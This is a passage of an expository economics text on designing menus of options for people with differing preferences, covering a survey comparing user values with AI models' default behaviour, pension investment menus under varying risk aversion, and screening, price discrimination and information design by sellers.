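### AI models as a menu

Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to AI models in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, treating the models as a menu for users with different values. They asked 1,649 adults in the United States how an AI assistant should behave in ten situations. Each situation set two values against each other, drawn from safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. In one of them, a user with few savings wants help writing a resignation letter after a bad day at work. The assistant can write the letter (autonomy) or first go through the consequences with the user (helpfulness).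 Participants saw each situation twice, with the options in a different order, and only consistent answers counted. A participant's type is the share of these answers that favoured each value.

Safety came first for 33% of participants, honesty for 23%, autonomy for 19%, helpfulness for 18% and equity for 8%. Of the 27 AI models that were asked the same questions, 23 answered consistently enough to be kept, and none of those put autonomy or helpfulness first. Participants' values can't be captured well by a single dimension, since the one along which they vary most explains only 35% of the variance.

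The main analysis uses a linear measure of welfare, which multiplies the user's weight on each value by the assistant's weight on it and adds up the products. Under this measure, each user's ideal assistant puts all its weight on that user's top value. The best menus also consist of these single-value designs, because a mixed design gives any group of users only an average of what the single-value designs would give them. There are five such designs, so only 31 menus need to be checked. The table shows the mean welfare loss, followed by the loss in the worst-served group when users are grouped by their top value.

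| Menu size | Best menu for the average user | Loss: mean / worst group | Best menu for the worst-served group | Loss: mean / worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honesty | 0.139 / 0.272 | Honesty | 0.139 / 0.272 |
| 2 | Honesty, autonomy | 0.074 / 0.247 | Autonomy, equity | 0.102 / 0.152 |
| 3 | Safety, honesty, autonomy | 0.032 / 0.215 | Honesty, autonomy, equity | 0.045 / 0.093 |
| 23 | Existing models | 0.140 / 0.201 | – | – |

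By this measure, two designs achieve 47% of the gain from full personalisation and three achieve 77%, while the 23 existing models do no better than the best single design. Greedy selection finds the best menu of every size for the average user, because each best menu contains the best menu one size smaller. It would miss the best pair for the worst-served group, because that pair doesn't include honesty. The diminishing-returns proof doesn't cover that objective, because it applies to a sum over all users.

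The linear measure oddly implies that a user who puts 25% of the weight on honesty and 20% on safety would be best served by an assistant that puts all its weight on honesty. Mitic and colleagues defend this by interpreting welfare as the chance that the assistant makes the same choice as the user, which is highest if it always makes the user's most likely choice. But they also report results for a more natural measure, the distance between the user's values and those of the nearest model.

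On this measure, one design at the centre of the population leaves a mean distance of 0.274. The 23 existing models reduce it to 0.226, and three well-placed designs reduce it to 0.217. The menu of pure honesty and pure autonomy, which did very well under linear welfare, leaves a mean distance of 0.817, far worse than the single central design. The best menu therefore depends heavily on how one measures welfare. Under both measures, though, existing models seem to offer too little autonomy. The best pair by distance includes a design with a weight of 0.31 on autonomy, about twice the highest autonomy weight among the 23 models.

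Three designs narrowly beat 23, but they remove only 21% of the distance that the single design leaves. A small reduction is expected with several traits. Five weights that must sum to one can vary in four independent directions, so average distance should fall roughly as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of designs. (The exponent would be −2/4 for squared distance.) Starting from the single design's 0.274, this predicts 0.230 for two designs and 0.208 for three, while the study found 0.235 and 0.217. If the formula holds, halving the distance would take about 16 designs, but the formula is meant for long menus, so the close match may be partly luck. Each participant's profile is based on only about ten choices, so some of the distance is measurement error that no menu could remove.

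The sample came from one country and the researchers chose the situations, so other populations or questions could favour different designs. The study tested models only with their default settings, and newer releases have since replaced several of those models. Users can get more than one option from a model by telling it how to behave, so the real menu may be wider than the 23 defaults.

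## Menus for people with different attitudes to risk, with the distribution known and unknown

In the quadratic model of the earlier sections, an error of a given size cost every agent the same. Attitudes to risk work differently. Completing the square for the pension fund's growth rate shows that a member of type γ, whose ideal share is m* = (μ − r)/(σ²γ), loses

½γσ²(m − m*)²

a year from holding m instead. The loss is again a squared error, but it carries the weight γ, so a member of type 10 loses ten times as much as a member of type 1 who is equally far from the ideal share. Balter and Schweizer work out the best menus for this case, first for a fund that knows how risk aversion varies among its members and then for one that knows only the range. A later version appeared in the *European Journal of Operational Research* in 2024, and its abstract describes the same results.

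The type γ is the member's *relative risk aversion*, which measures how quickly extra money loses value as a person gets richer. When wealth doubles, the value of one more euro falls by a factor of 2^γ. Suppose a member has equal chances of retiring with €50,000 or €150,000. A member of type 1 would accept a certain €86,600 instead, and a member of type 10 would accept €54,000. These amounts are called certainty equivalents. Balter and Schweizer assume that every γ lies between two limits, a and b, which are 1 and 10 in the examples below. Shares again return 4 percentage points more than the safe asset, with a volatility of 20%, so the ideal share of wealth to invest in them is 1/γ.

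### Why the planner averages certainty equivalents

A fund could add up its members' utilities instead, but utilities have no common scale, so the result would depend on arbitrary units. The usual formula for type γ, (x^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), gives everyone the same marginal utility when savings x equal 1, the starting amount. If savings halve, one more euro adds 512 times as much to the utility of type 10 as to that of type 1, and if savings double, the reverse is true. The fund would favour cautious members when savings fall and bold members when savings grow, only because the formula takes the starting amount as its unit. Certainty equivalents are all in euros, and a fund can find them by asking members what sure amount they would accept in place of a gamble.

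A well-known theorem, published by the economist John Harsanyi in 1955, seems to rule this approach out. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains it. The theorem assumes that individual and overall good both follow expected utility theory, and that a prospect is better overall if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Overall good must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

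The core of the proof compares two coin tosses. One gives Ann and Bob either a prize each or nothing. The other gives a prize to exactly one of them. Each person has the same odds in both, so the two tosses are equally good overall. Under expected utility theory, the value of both winning plus the value of neither winning must then equal the value of Ann winning alone plus the value of Bob winning alone. The total value is therefore the sum of the values of the two prizes.

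Balter and Schweizer's planner never goes against a unanimous preference, and so must violate expected utility theory. In most of their results the planner averages the logarithms of the certainty equivalents, which amounts to averaging growth rates and to ranking decisions by the product of the certainty equivalents. With one member of type 1 and one of type 2, the planner is indifferent between giving each of them 1 and giving the first 4 and the second ¼, since both products are 1. A coin toss between these two outcomes is worth 2 to the first member and 0.4 to the second, a product of only 0.8. The planner therefore considers a toss between two equally good outcomes worse than either, which expected utility theory forbids.

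Some economists reject expected utility theory for social decisions because tossing a coin for something two people want seems fairer than simply giving it to one of them. This argument favours the toss, so it can't justify a planner's dislike of it.

A better defence is that Harsanyi's theorem does not specify the weights. A fund that followed it would need a weight for each risk type, and could not get one from any record of members' choices. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that Amartya Sen thought Harsanyi's theorems were hardly relevant to social ethics, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe the standard objection that the utility numbers may not measure well-being at all. Certainty equivalents also involve a value judgement, that a sure euro counts the same whoever would accept it. For a pension fund, that judgement seems easier to defend than a set of weights that nobody can check.

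Eden (2020), in *Welfare Analysis with Heterogeneous Risk Preferences*, also builds social welfare from certainty equivalents, but uses people's own attitudes to risk to decide how bad inequality is. Suppose half of a population has an income of 1 and half has 4, and that types 1 and 2 are equally common. If each person treats this distribution as a lottery, type 1 values it at 2 and type 2 at 1.6. The two types then value an equal-odds lottery between 2 and 1.6 at 1.79 and 1.78. Repeating this process leads to a single value of about 1.78, the equal income that society would accept in place of the unequal ones.

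### How the planner's dislike of inequality changes the decision

Balter and Schweizer's planner has a separate parameter for inequality aversion, η. At η = 0 the planner averages the members' certainty equivalents, and at η = 1 it averages their logarithms. As η grows without limit, only the worst-off member counts. This is always the most risk-averse member, because for any given holding of shares the certainty equivalent falls as γ rises.

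With η = 1, the best single decision is the ideal share of the average type, 1/E[γ], so the planner needs to know only the mean of γ. For a fund with half its members at type 1 and half at type 10, this gives the 18% found earlier. Over 30 years, a planner with η = 0 would choose 20% and one with η = 5 would choose 15%. The differences are modest because a single decision already favours cautious members, who lose most from an error.

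When η differs from 1, the best share also depends on the time left. The planner with η = 5 who chooses 15% for 30 years would prefer 16% after 15 years, and so has to commit in advance or expect to change the share later. This problem does not arise at η = 1, where the planner can also ignore differences in wealth between members. All but one of the remaining results use η = 1.

The exception is the result that a planner who assigns members to groups does no better than one who posts a list. It holds for any η. Suppose the menu contains a share m1 and a smaller share m2. A member is indifferent between them when

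(μ − r)(m1 − m2) = ½γσ²(m1² − m2²).

Dividing by σ²γ(m1 − m2) gives m* = ½(m1 + m2), so the indifferent member's ideal share lies halfway between the two options. If the options are ideal for types Γ1 and Γ2, the indifferent type g satisfies

1/g = ½(1/Γ1 + 1/Γ2),

which makes g the harmonic mean of Γ1 and Γ2. For options that suit types 2 and 6, the boundary is at 3 instead of 4.

When the planner draws the boundary between two groups, moving one member across it changes that member's certainty equivalent. It also changes the make-up of both groups, but each option is already the best for its group, so a tiny adjustment to the options gains nothing. The planner should therefore move a member only if that member would prefer the other group's option, and the best boundary is where members are indifferent between the two options. This is the counterpart of the midpoint rule in the Lloyd-Max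 conditions.

### What a menu achieves when the distribution is known

With the best menu of n options, average growth is

Wn = r + ½((μ − r)/σ)² × En,

where En is the only part that depends on members' preferences. (It is a number, unlike the average E[·].) For a single decision E1 = 1/E[γ], and for personalised decisions E∞ = E[1/γ]. For n options, En adds up, over the groups, the fraction of members in the group divided by the group's mean γ. In the example, each unit of E is worth 2 percentage points of growth a year.

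If types are spread evenly between 1 and 10, each of the best boundaries is the same multiple of the one before. With two options, the boundary is at 3.16, and the options put 48% and 15% in shares. With four options, the boundaries are at 1.78, 3.16 and 5.62, and the options put 72%, 40%, 23% and 13% in shares. The boldest of the four serves only 9% of members, while the most cautious serves 49%. The boundaries are closer together for bold members because the ideal percentage in shares varies more among them. It falls from 100% to 50% between types 1 and 2, but only from 11% to 10% between types 9 and 10.

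| Options | Growth above the safe rate, evenly spread types | Share of the gain | E∞/En, evenly spread types | Bound on E∞/En, any distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0% | 1.41 | 3.03 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 66% | 1.11 | 1.37 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 91% | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| Unlimited | 0.51 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns are ratios of E, which leaves out the safe return, so they are not ratios of total welfare. Including a safe return of 2% would reduce the 1.41 to 1.06. Personalisation is worth 0.15 percentage points a year, which raises the certainty equivalent by about 4.5% after 30 years.

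The bound in the last column is

E∞ ≤ ¼[(b/a)^(1/n) + (a/b)^(1/n) + 2] × En.

The proof starts with one option.

1. The curve 1/γ lies below the straight line that joins its endpoints at a and b. Averaging over members gives E∞ ≤ (a + b − g)/(ab), where g is the mean type.
2. The product g(a + b − g) is largest when g is halfway between a and b, so it is at most (a + b)²/4. Dividing by g and using E1 = 1/g gives E∞ ≤ (a + b)²/(4ab) × E1, which is the bound for n = 1.
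3. For n options, cut the range into n intervals whose upper ends are all (b/a)^(1/n) times their lower ends, and apply the one-option bound within each. The best menu does at least as well as this one.

No distribution reaches the bound when the menu has two or more options, although Balter and Schweizer call it sharp for menus of any length. With two options and a range from 1 to 10, reaching it would require every member to be of type 1, 3.16 or 10, with the middle type split between the two options. Middle members are indifferent between the options, so the planner can put them all in the bolder one without reducing welfare, then raise welfare by fitting the cautious one to type 10 alone. In populations of these three types, the ratio never exceeds about 1.2, while the bound is 1.37.

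Only the ratio b/a matters, so a range from 2 to 20 needs no more options than a range from 1 to 10. The number of options need grow only with the logarithm of this ratio. Four options when b/a is 10, or eight when it is 100, suffice to guarantee that personalised decisions achieve at most 1.1 times as much as the menu, measured by E.

### How much risk aversion actually varies

If γ stays close to its mean, the gap between E∞ and E1 is roughly Var(γ)/E[γ]³. The gap grows with the variance of γ and shrinks as its mean rises, so personalisation adds little when members are all cautious to a similar degree.

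*The Cross-Section of Household Preferences* (Sodini, Calvet and colleagues, 2021) estimates risk aversion from the wealth and portfolios of a large panel of Swedish households. The median estimate is 7.50 and the standard deviation is only 0.97. If we use the median as the mean, the formula gives a value of personalisation below 0.005 percentage points a year, about a thirtieth of its value when types are spread evenly from 1 to 10. If a fund's members resembled these households, one well-chosen mix would suit nearly all of them.

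Survey evidence suggests otherwise. Alserda, Dellaert and colleagues (2019), in *Individual pension risk preference elicitation and collective asset allocation with heterogeneity*, questioned 7,894 members of five Dutch pension plans. They found strong differences in risk preferences, and members' characteristics only partly predicted these differences. Members chose between a safe lottery, which paid 60% or 70% of their current net income in retirement, and a risky one, which paid 40% or 90%. The chance of the better result rose with each question, and more cautious members switched to the risky lottery later. The researchers combined these answers with two other measures to reduce noise.

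Under the power utility formula, a member of type 1 should switch when the chance of the better result reaches 62%, type 5 at 92% and type 10 at 99%. Such questions therefore distinguish between bold types much better than between cautious ones. Confusing two cautious types does little harm, though, since a member of type 8 who gets the mix meant for type 10 loses 0.01 percentage points a year. Noisy answers can still make preferences look more varied than they are, so the survey may make a menu seem more useful than it is.

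Alserda and colleagues also distinguish two sources of loss: a plan's mix may be wrong for its average member, and members differ from the average. Suppose a fund whose types spread evenly from 1 to 10 holds 10% in shares. Members lose 0.22 percentage points a year against personalised decisions. Of this, 0.07 arises because the fund is too cautious for its average member, and it could recover that amount by surveying a sample and moving to 18% in shares. Recovering the other 0.15 requires a menu or knowledge of each member's type. The five Dutch plans caused large welfare losses because they invested more safely than their members wanted, so a better single mix could have removed part of the loss.

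### Choosing without knowing the distribution

Now suppose the fund knows only that γ lies between a and b. One rule for such cases is *maximin*, which makes the worst possible average welfare as high as possible. Balter and Schweizer describe it as a game against an adversary who picks the distribution that gives the lowest average welfare. If the planner puts any money in shares, growth falls as γ rises, so the adversary makes every member type b. The planner's best reply is to put 1/b, or 10%, in shares.

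This answer is of little use. If all members are type 1, they gain 0.38 points a year over the safe rate instead of 2.00. Maximin also gives no reason to offer a menu, since further options do not help a population made up entirely of type 10. The worst case is bad only because very cautious people gain little from shares under any policy, not because of the planner's ignorance.

*Minimax regret* focuses on the cost of ignorance. Regret is the welfare lost against the best decision the planner could have made knowing the distribution, and the rule makes the largest possible regret as small as possible. With one option, only the mean type g matters, and the regret from choosing m, in percentage points a year, is

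2(1 − gm)²/g.

For a given m, this is a convex function of g, so it is largest at one end of the range. Choosing a higher m reduces the regret if everyone is of type a and increases it if everyone is of type b. The best m makes these two regrets equal, and it is the ideal share for type √(ab), the geometric mean of the limits.

For a range from 1 to 10, √(ab) is 3.16 and the option is 32% in shares. Regret is 0.94 points at either end of the range. The adversary's best strategy is to make everyone type 1 with a probability of 76% and everyone type 10 otherwise. The expected type is then 3.16, so the planner can do no better than the 32% option.

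Cautious members do badly under the rule when there is only one option. A member of type 10 who holds 32% in shares does 0.74 points a year worse than with no shares. Cutting the holding to 10% would leave that member 0.94 points better off and a member of type 1 only 0.68 points worse off, but the rule excludes the cut because it would raise the largest regret from 0.94 to 1.62.

### The robust menu

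With n options, minimax regret gives a menu that Balter and Schweizer describe by the types it targets. Let

hᵢ = √a × i/n + √b × (n − i)/n,

which falls in equal steps from √b to √a. Option i is ideal for type ab/(hᵢ₋₁hᵢ), and members of type ab/hᵢ² are indifferent between options i and i + 1.

There is an easier way to compute it in the example, where the ideal share is 1/γ. We take the square roots of the ideal shares at the two ends of the range, divide the interval between them into n equal steps, and multiply each pair of neighbouring points to get the n options. For types 1 and 10, the square roots are 1 and 0.316. With two options, the midpoint is 0.658, so the options are shares of 1 × 0.658 = 66% and 0.658 × 0.316 = 21%. These are ideal for types 1.52 and 4.81, and the boundary between them is at type 2.31.

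The worst-served members are those at the two ends and at the boundary:

| Type | Ideal share | Option chosen | Growth above the safe rate: ideal | Growth above the safe rate: menu | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 66% | 2.00 | 1.77 | 0.23 |
| 2.31 | 43% | 66% or 21% | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 10% | 21% | 0.20 | −0.03 | 0.23 |

The largest loss is the same in every group because the groups are equally wide when measured by the square root of the ideal share. If t is the square root of a member's ideal share and the member's option is t × t′, the member loses 2(t − t′)² points. For a member at one edge of a group, t′ is the square root at the other edge, so the loss depends only on the group's width. Members inside the group lose less.

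In general, no member loses more than

(μ − r)²/(2σ²n²) × (1/√a − 1/√b)²

a year against a personalised decision. If no individual loses more than this, the average loss can't exceed it either, whatever the distribution. In the example, the limit is 0.94/n² points. The 1/n² rate therefore survives complete ignorance of how types vary within the range.

No other fixed menu of n options has a smaller worst-case loss. If no member is to lose more than 2δ² points, each option can serve only members whose values of t lie within an interval of length δ. The n options together must cover the whole interval from 1/√b to 1/√a, so nδ must be at least 1/√a − 1/√b.

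This argument also fills a gap in the original derivation. Balter and Schweizer show that if the game has an equilibrium in which the planner uses a fixed menu, that menu must be this one, but they don't construct the equilibrium. No such equilibrium exists with two or more options, because the adversary would have to mix over the worst-served types, and the planner could again move the indifferent members into the bolder options and refit the most cautious option to type b. The guarantee still holds because it concerns individual members' losses.

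### What knowledge of the distribution adds

The next table compares this robust menu with the best menu for a known distribution, when types are in fact spread evenly from 1 to 10. Figures are in percentage points a year, and growth is measured above the safe rate. Personalised decisions would yield 0.512.

| Options | Growth, distribution known | Growth, robust menu | Cost of not knowing | Largest possible loss to any member from the robust menu |
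|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.364 | 0.165 | 0.199 | 0.935 |
| 2 | 0.462 | 0.430 | 0.032 | 0.234 |
| 4 | 0.498 | 0.492 | 0.006 | 0.058 |

If the fund offers one option, it gains more from learning the distribution than it would then gain from learning each member's type. If it offers four, it gains little from either. A longer menu therefore substitutes for both kinds of information, as long as members choose well.

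A fund might prefer to protect members in proportion to what they could have gained. *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions* proposes such a rule for decisions with several goals whose relative importance is unknown. The rule maximises the worst ratio between the result and the best possible result. Applied to growth above the safe rate, it gives a single option of 18% in shares, and every member between types 1 and 10 gets at least 33% of the best result possible for them. With two options, it gives 48% and 15% in shares, and every member gets at least 73%.

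These menus were also best for evenly spread types, and the guarantees are the reciprocals of Balter and Schweizer's factors, 3.03 and 1.37. Their bound is therefore what a planner can guarantee each member without knowing the distribution.

With two options, type 1 loses about 0.54 points and type 10 about 0.05 under the ratio rule, whereas each loses 0.23 under minimax regret. A fund that mainly wants to avoid exposing cautious members to too much risk therefore has reason to prefer the ratio rule. But the ratios, unlike regret, depend on treating the safe return as zero.

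### Where the results stop applying

The robust menu depends on knowing the limits of members' types, and the lower limit matters far more than the upper. The largest regret rises to about 2.6 times its former level if the boldest member is of type 0.5 instead of 1, but by only 29% if the most cautious member is of type 20 instead of 10. Overlooking a few very bold members is therefore more dangerous than overlooking a few very cautious ones. The fund can even do without an upper limit: for types from 1 to infinity, the robust pair of options is 50% and 0% in shares, and nobody loses more than half a point a year.

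The calculations also assume that returns are lognormal, with a constant average and volatility. All members should then hold the same mix of risky assets and differ only in how much of it they hold, so one dimension of choice is enough, even with hundreds of assets. If members disagree about which shares to own, the slower rates for several traits apply.

Uncertainty about the return on shares may do more harm than uncertainty about members. If volatility is 20%, the average return still has a standard error of 2 percentage points after 100 years of data. A member of type 4 should hold 12.5% in shares if the true advantage of shares is 2 points instead of 4, and 37.5% if it is 6 points. Balter, van den Goorbergh and Schweizer (2023), in *The impact of uncertainty in risk preferences and risk capacities*, conclude that uncertainty about the return will often outweigh uncertainty about a member's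 risk aversion or future income.

Balter and colleagues also relax the assumption that members know their own γ and that it never changes. This matters in the Netherlands, where a new pension law requires funds to measure members' risk preferences and adjust their investments accordingly. In simulations of a working life, following a somewhat unsuitable strategy for up to ten years hardly reduced welfare if the member then switched to the right one. Limits on borrowing helped, because they capped how much risk a young member could take. The main exception was a member who had taken too much investment risk and then had an unexpected drop in contributions, for instance through disability. Balter and colleagues suggest that full personalisation may not be necessary.

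There is some evidence that savers can choose sensibly from a menu. In *Stated product choices of heterogeneous agents are largely consistent with standard models* (2023), relatively experienced and well-educated Dutch savers stated choices that largely fit those models, though they are probably better at choosing than most savers. The same mathematics applies to one person who is unsure of their own risk aversion, or to an automated adviser that is still learning a client's. For the adviser, the distribution describes what it believes about that client, and the value of personalisation is the most that learning the client's type could be worth.

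## When the designer and the agents want different things

So far, agents have wanted what the planner wanted, so an extra option could never lower welfare and an unlimited menu reached the full-information benchmark. Neither result holds when interests conflict, as when a seller wants buyers to pay more or a hospital department wants a bigger budget than the hospital thinks it needs. These conflicts cause losses that no number of options can remove, and the planner may do better by leaving some options out.

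### Information rents

*Screening and Segmenting* (Bergemann, Heumann and Wang, 2024) illustrates the problem with two types of buyer. Type 1 buyers value each unit of a good at 1, and type 2 buyers value each unit at 2. Producing q units for a buyer costs q²/2, as before, so the efficient quantities are one unit for type 1 and two units for type 2. Suppose three quarters of the buyers are type 1. A seller who could see types would charge type 1 buyers 1 for one unit and type 2 buyers 4 for two units, the most each would pay.

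This menu fails if the seller cannot see types. A type 2 buyer could gain 1 by buying the single unit for 1, but would gain nothing by buying two units for 4. To sell the pair, the seller has to cut its price to 3. Each type 2 buyer then gains 1, which is called an information rent.

The rent equals the quantity offered to type 1 times the difference between the two valuations, so the seller can reduce it by offering type 1 less. Suppose the small option falls from 1 unit to 1 − x. The rent falls by x for a quarter of the buyers, which saves the seller x/4 on average. The surplus from type 1 falls by x²/2 for three quarters of the buyers, an average loss of 3x²/8. Because surplus is flat at its peak, a small enough cut always saves more rent than it loses in surplus, so a profit-maximising seller always makes some cut. Here the most profitable cut is x = ⅓, which raises average profit from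 0.625 to 0.667 and lowers total welfare from 0.875 to 0.833. If the two types were equally common, the seller would stop serving type 1 altogether.

### Virtual values

The same reasoning works when types spread evenly between 0 and 1. The seller now chooses a quantity q(θ) for every type.

1. A buyer's rent grows with type at the rate q(θ), because a slightly higher type could take the same option and value each of its q(θ) units slightly more. If the lowest type gets no rent, type θ gets the sum of q(s) over all types s below θ.
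2. Offering more to type s therefore raises the rent of everyone above s, who make up a fraction 1 − s of the buyers. The average rent is ∫(1 − s)q(s) ds.
3. Profit is total surplus minus rents, or ∫[θq − q²/2 − (1 − θ)q] dθ. This simplifies to ∫[(2θ − 1)q − q²/2] dθ.

The last expression has the same form as total surplus, with 2θ − 1 in place of θ. Economists call 2θ − 1 the *virtual value* of type θ. For other distributions it is

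θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ),

where F(θ) is the fraction of buyers below θ and f is the density of types. As Bergemann and colleagues explain, a seller can solve the profit problem as if it were a welfare problem, as long as virtual values replace true ones and rise with type. The mirror image arises in procurement, where a buyer does not know a supplier's costs. Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1997), in *Contract Complexity, Incentives, and the Value of Delegation*, show that such a buyer plans as if costs were higher than they really are.

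The welfare-maximising quantity was q = θ, so the profit-maximising quantity is

q = max(2θ − 1, 0).

The seller charges q/2 + q²/4 for q units. The lower half of the buyers get nothing, and type ¾ gets half a unit instead of the efficient three quarters. Only type 1 gets the efficient quantity, because no higher type could imitate it, so the seller gains nothing by reducing that type's quantity.

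Profit averages 1/12 and rents average 1/24, so total welfare is 1/8, compared with the full-information benchmark of 1/6. The loss of 1/24 comes equally from buyers who get nothing and buyers who get too little.

A benevolent planner who gave everyone half a unit would also reach 1/8, so the seller's unlimited menu secures none of the gain from personalisation. The exact tie depends on the even spread of types, but it shows that a conflict of interest can lose as much welfare as limiting a benevolent planner to one option.

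Short menus add to the loss because the seller also serves fewer buyers. With one quantity on offer, the seller supplies only the top third of buyers and total welfare is 0.111. With two, the top 40% buy and total welfare is 0.120.

### Who gains when the seller learns the types

If the seller could see every buyer's type and set personal prices, total welfare would rise from 1/8 to 1/6. The seller would receive all of the 1/6, a gain of 1/12, and the buyers would lose their entire surplus of 1/24. Information about types is therefore worth 1/24 to a planner who counts everyone equally and −1/24 to one who counts only buyers. A planner should welcome it unless they value a gain to buyers more than twice as much as an equal gain to the seller.

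A regulator could also raise total welfare to 1/6 without knowing any types, by making the seller charge only the cost. Buyers would then get all of the surplus. When conflict causes the loss, a planner can either learn the types or change the seller's incentives, and who gets the surplus depends on which it does.

Partial information can have almost any effect. *The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2015) studies a seller whose buyers each want at most one unit of a good. The seller uses some information about buyers to sort them into segments and sets a price for each segment. However the segments are drawn, buyers on average cannot end up worse off than if they bought nothing, the seller cannot earn less than with a single price, and their combined surplus cannot exceed the surplus from efficient trade. The paper proves that every division of surplus within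 these limits results from some segmentation.

An example with 18 buyers shows how this is possible. Six buyers value the good at 1, six at 2 and six at 3, and production costs nothing. The seller's most profitable single price is 2, which earns 24. Now suppose the seller learns which of three segments each buyer belongs to.

| Segment | Buyers with value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Prices that earn the most | Revenue |
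|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1, 2 or 3 | 12 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3 | 6 |
| Third | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

The seller earns 24 whichever of these prices it picks. If it picks the lowest price in each segment, everybody buys, and the buyers' surplus doubles from 6 to 12. If it picks the highest, everyone who buys pays their full valuation, and the buyers' surplus falls to zero. A slight change in the segments would make the seller strictly prefer the low prices or the high ones. A seller who knew each buyer's exact valuation would earn 36 and leave the buyers no surplus.

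To help buyers by segmenting the market, an intermediary such as an internet platform must know their valuations but tell the seller only part of what it knows. It must also assign buyers with the same valuation to different segments, where they face different prices. According to the 2013 version of the paper, buyers who understood this would still have a reason to hide their valuations from the platform.

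### Segments when the seller also offers a menu

A seller who can vary quantities as well as prices will offer a different menu in each segment. Some of the loss remains unless the seller gets all the surplus, because the seller still distorts quantities to reduce buyers' rents. Segmentation can still help both the seller and buyers by grouping low types with fewer high types, so that the seller saves less rent by cutting the quantities meant for low types.

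When types are evenly spread, the formulas in *Screening and Segmenting* give the segmentation that is best for buyers. Each segment contains types ranging from a different lowest type up to 1. Types below ⅔ get θ/2 units, including those below ½, whom the seller refused to serve with a single menu. Types above ⅔ get 2θ − 1 as before. A buyer of a given type gets the same quantity in every segment, and only a fixed fee differs.

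The buyers' surplus rises by a third, from 0.042 to 0.056, and profit rises from 0.083 to 0.093. Total welfare reaches 0.148, which recovers 56% of the welfare lost under the seller's single menu. The 56% applies to the segments that are best for buyers, and a seller who could choose would prefer to learn every type exactly.

In some markets no segmentation can help buyers. With the same costs, and with types spread evenly between two limits, this happens whenever the highest type is at most 1.5 times the lowest, because the seller then has relatively little rent to save by cutting quantities.

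### When more data is always harmful

A regulator deciding whether a company may collect data rarely knows what the company has already learned or will learn next. Farboodi, Haghpanah and Shourideh (2025), in *Good Data and Bad Data*, therefore look for markets in which additional information always lowers surplus or always raises it. In their model, a seller can learn at most which group a buyer belongs to, and valuations still vary within a group.

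A simple example, which goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920, shows how information can do harm. Two groups buy 4 − p and 6 − p units at a price of p, and production costs nothing. The seller's most profitable single price is 2.5, at which it sells 5 units. If the seller can tell the groups apart, it charges them 2 and 3 and still sells 5 units, but half a unit now goes to buyers who value the good at between 2 and 2.5 instead of buyers who value it at between 2.5 and 3. Buyers lose 0.75, the seller gains 0.5, and total surplus falls by 0.25.

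Farboodi and colleagues extend this result beyond straight-line demand. They consider groups whose demand curves are shifted or stretched copies of a single curve. The groups must be similar enough that the best price for any one of them would attract some but not all buyers in every other group. If valuations along the original curve have a log-concave density, as the uniform and normal distributions do, any additional information lowers both buyers' surplus and total surplus.

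They trace the overall effect to three changes in prices. First, information spreads out the prices that members of the same group pay. Second, it gives more of the price cuts to one group than to another. Third, the cuts may be larger or smaller than the increases. More information is always bad if all three effects are negative and always good if all three are positive. Neither guarantee holds when valuations within each group are nearly identical, which is consistent with the 18-buyer example.

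A regulator can therefore sometimes reject data collection without knowing what data the company already has. But the guarantee requires knowing the shape of demand in each group, which may be just as hard to find out.

### When the seller decides what buyers know

So far buyers have known their own types, but on many online platforms the seller may know more about how well a product suits a buyer than the buyer does. Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2025), in *Screening with Persuasion*, study a seller who cannot set personal prices but chooses the menu and how much buyers learn about their own valuations, for example through recommendations. They prove that the most profitable menu is always finite, even if types vary continuously and adding options costs nothing.

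A seller can merge a narrow band of types by giving them the same quantity and telling them only that they belong to the band. Merging the quantities causes a loss only within the band, and the loss is tiny because each quantity was already close to the best one. Merging the information lets the seller charge more for the step up to that quantity. The lowest type in the band previously limited this price, but now every member expects to have the band's average valuation. All higher types pay the increase too. If the band is narrow enough, this gain always exceeds the loss.

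This also works with discrete types. With equally common and equally spaced values, and a fixed stock of goods to match, merging the two lowest values raises profit when there are five or more values. With unequal frequencies, some merging is always profitable if the entropy of the values exceeds that of nine equally common values. Entropy measures variety and is higher when buyers are spread more evenly over more values.

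The most profitable menu has just one item if the marginal cost of quality rises at a constant or increasing rate and the distribution of types has no long, thin upper tail. Our example of evenly spread types and a cost of q²/2 meets both conditions. The seller tells buyers only whether their type is above ⅓, and offers ⅔ of a unit for 4/9. Buyers above the cutoff expect their type to be ⅔ on average, so they are just willing to pay. Those between ⅓ and ⅔ unknowingly pay more than the item is worth to them, those above ⅔ pay less than it is worth to them, and the average gain is zero.

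| Arrangement | Seller | Buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices equal to cost | 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Seller's best menu, buyers know their types | 0.083 | 0.042 | 0.125 |
| The same, with the segments that are best for buyers | 0.093 | 0.056 | 0.148 |
| Seller decides what buyers learn | 0.148 | 0 | 0.148 |
| Seller sets personal prices | 0.167 | 0 | 0.167 |

Withholding information raises total welfare here from 0.125 to 0.148. Buyers get no rent on average, so the seller keeps the whole surplus and has reason to make it as large as a one-item menu allows. A benevolent planner limited to offering one quantity and the option of buying nothing would choose the same quantity and serve the same types.

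The seller still doesn't offer a second quantity, even though one would increase welfare further. If it split buyers at 0.2 and 0.6 and sold 0.4 units to the middle group and 0.8 to the top one, total welfare would rise to 0.160. But the seller would have to leave the top group a rent averaging 0.064 across all buyers, so profit would fall from 0.148 to 0.096.

Short menus are therefore poor evidence that options are costly. A seller who controlled what buyers knew would stop adding options early even if each one cost the seller nothing, and Miravete's method for telephone companies would then wrongly estimate a high cost.

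The result depends on all buyers preferring higher quality but differing in how much they value it. If buyers instead want different varieties, a seller does best by telling each buyer which variety suits them and charging everyone the same high price. *Screening with Persuasion* suggests that tiered memberships fit the first case and film recommendations fit the second. The theory also assumes that buyers start with no private knowledge of their own types. A seller can't make buyers forget what they already know, so the model fits unfamiliar products better than ones people buy every week.

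### Delegation without payments

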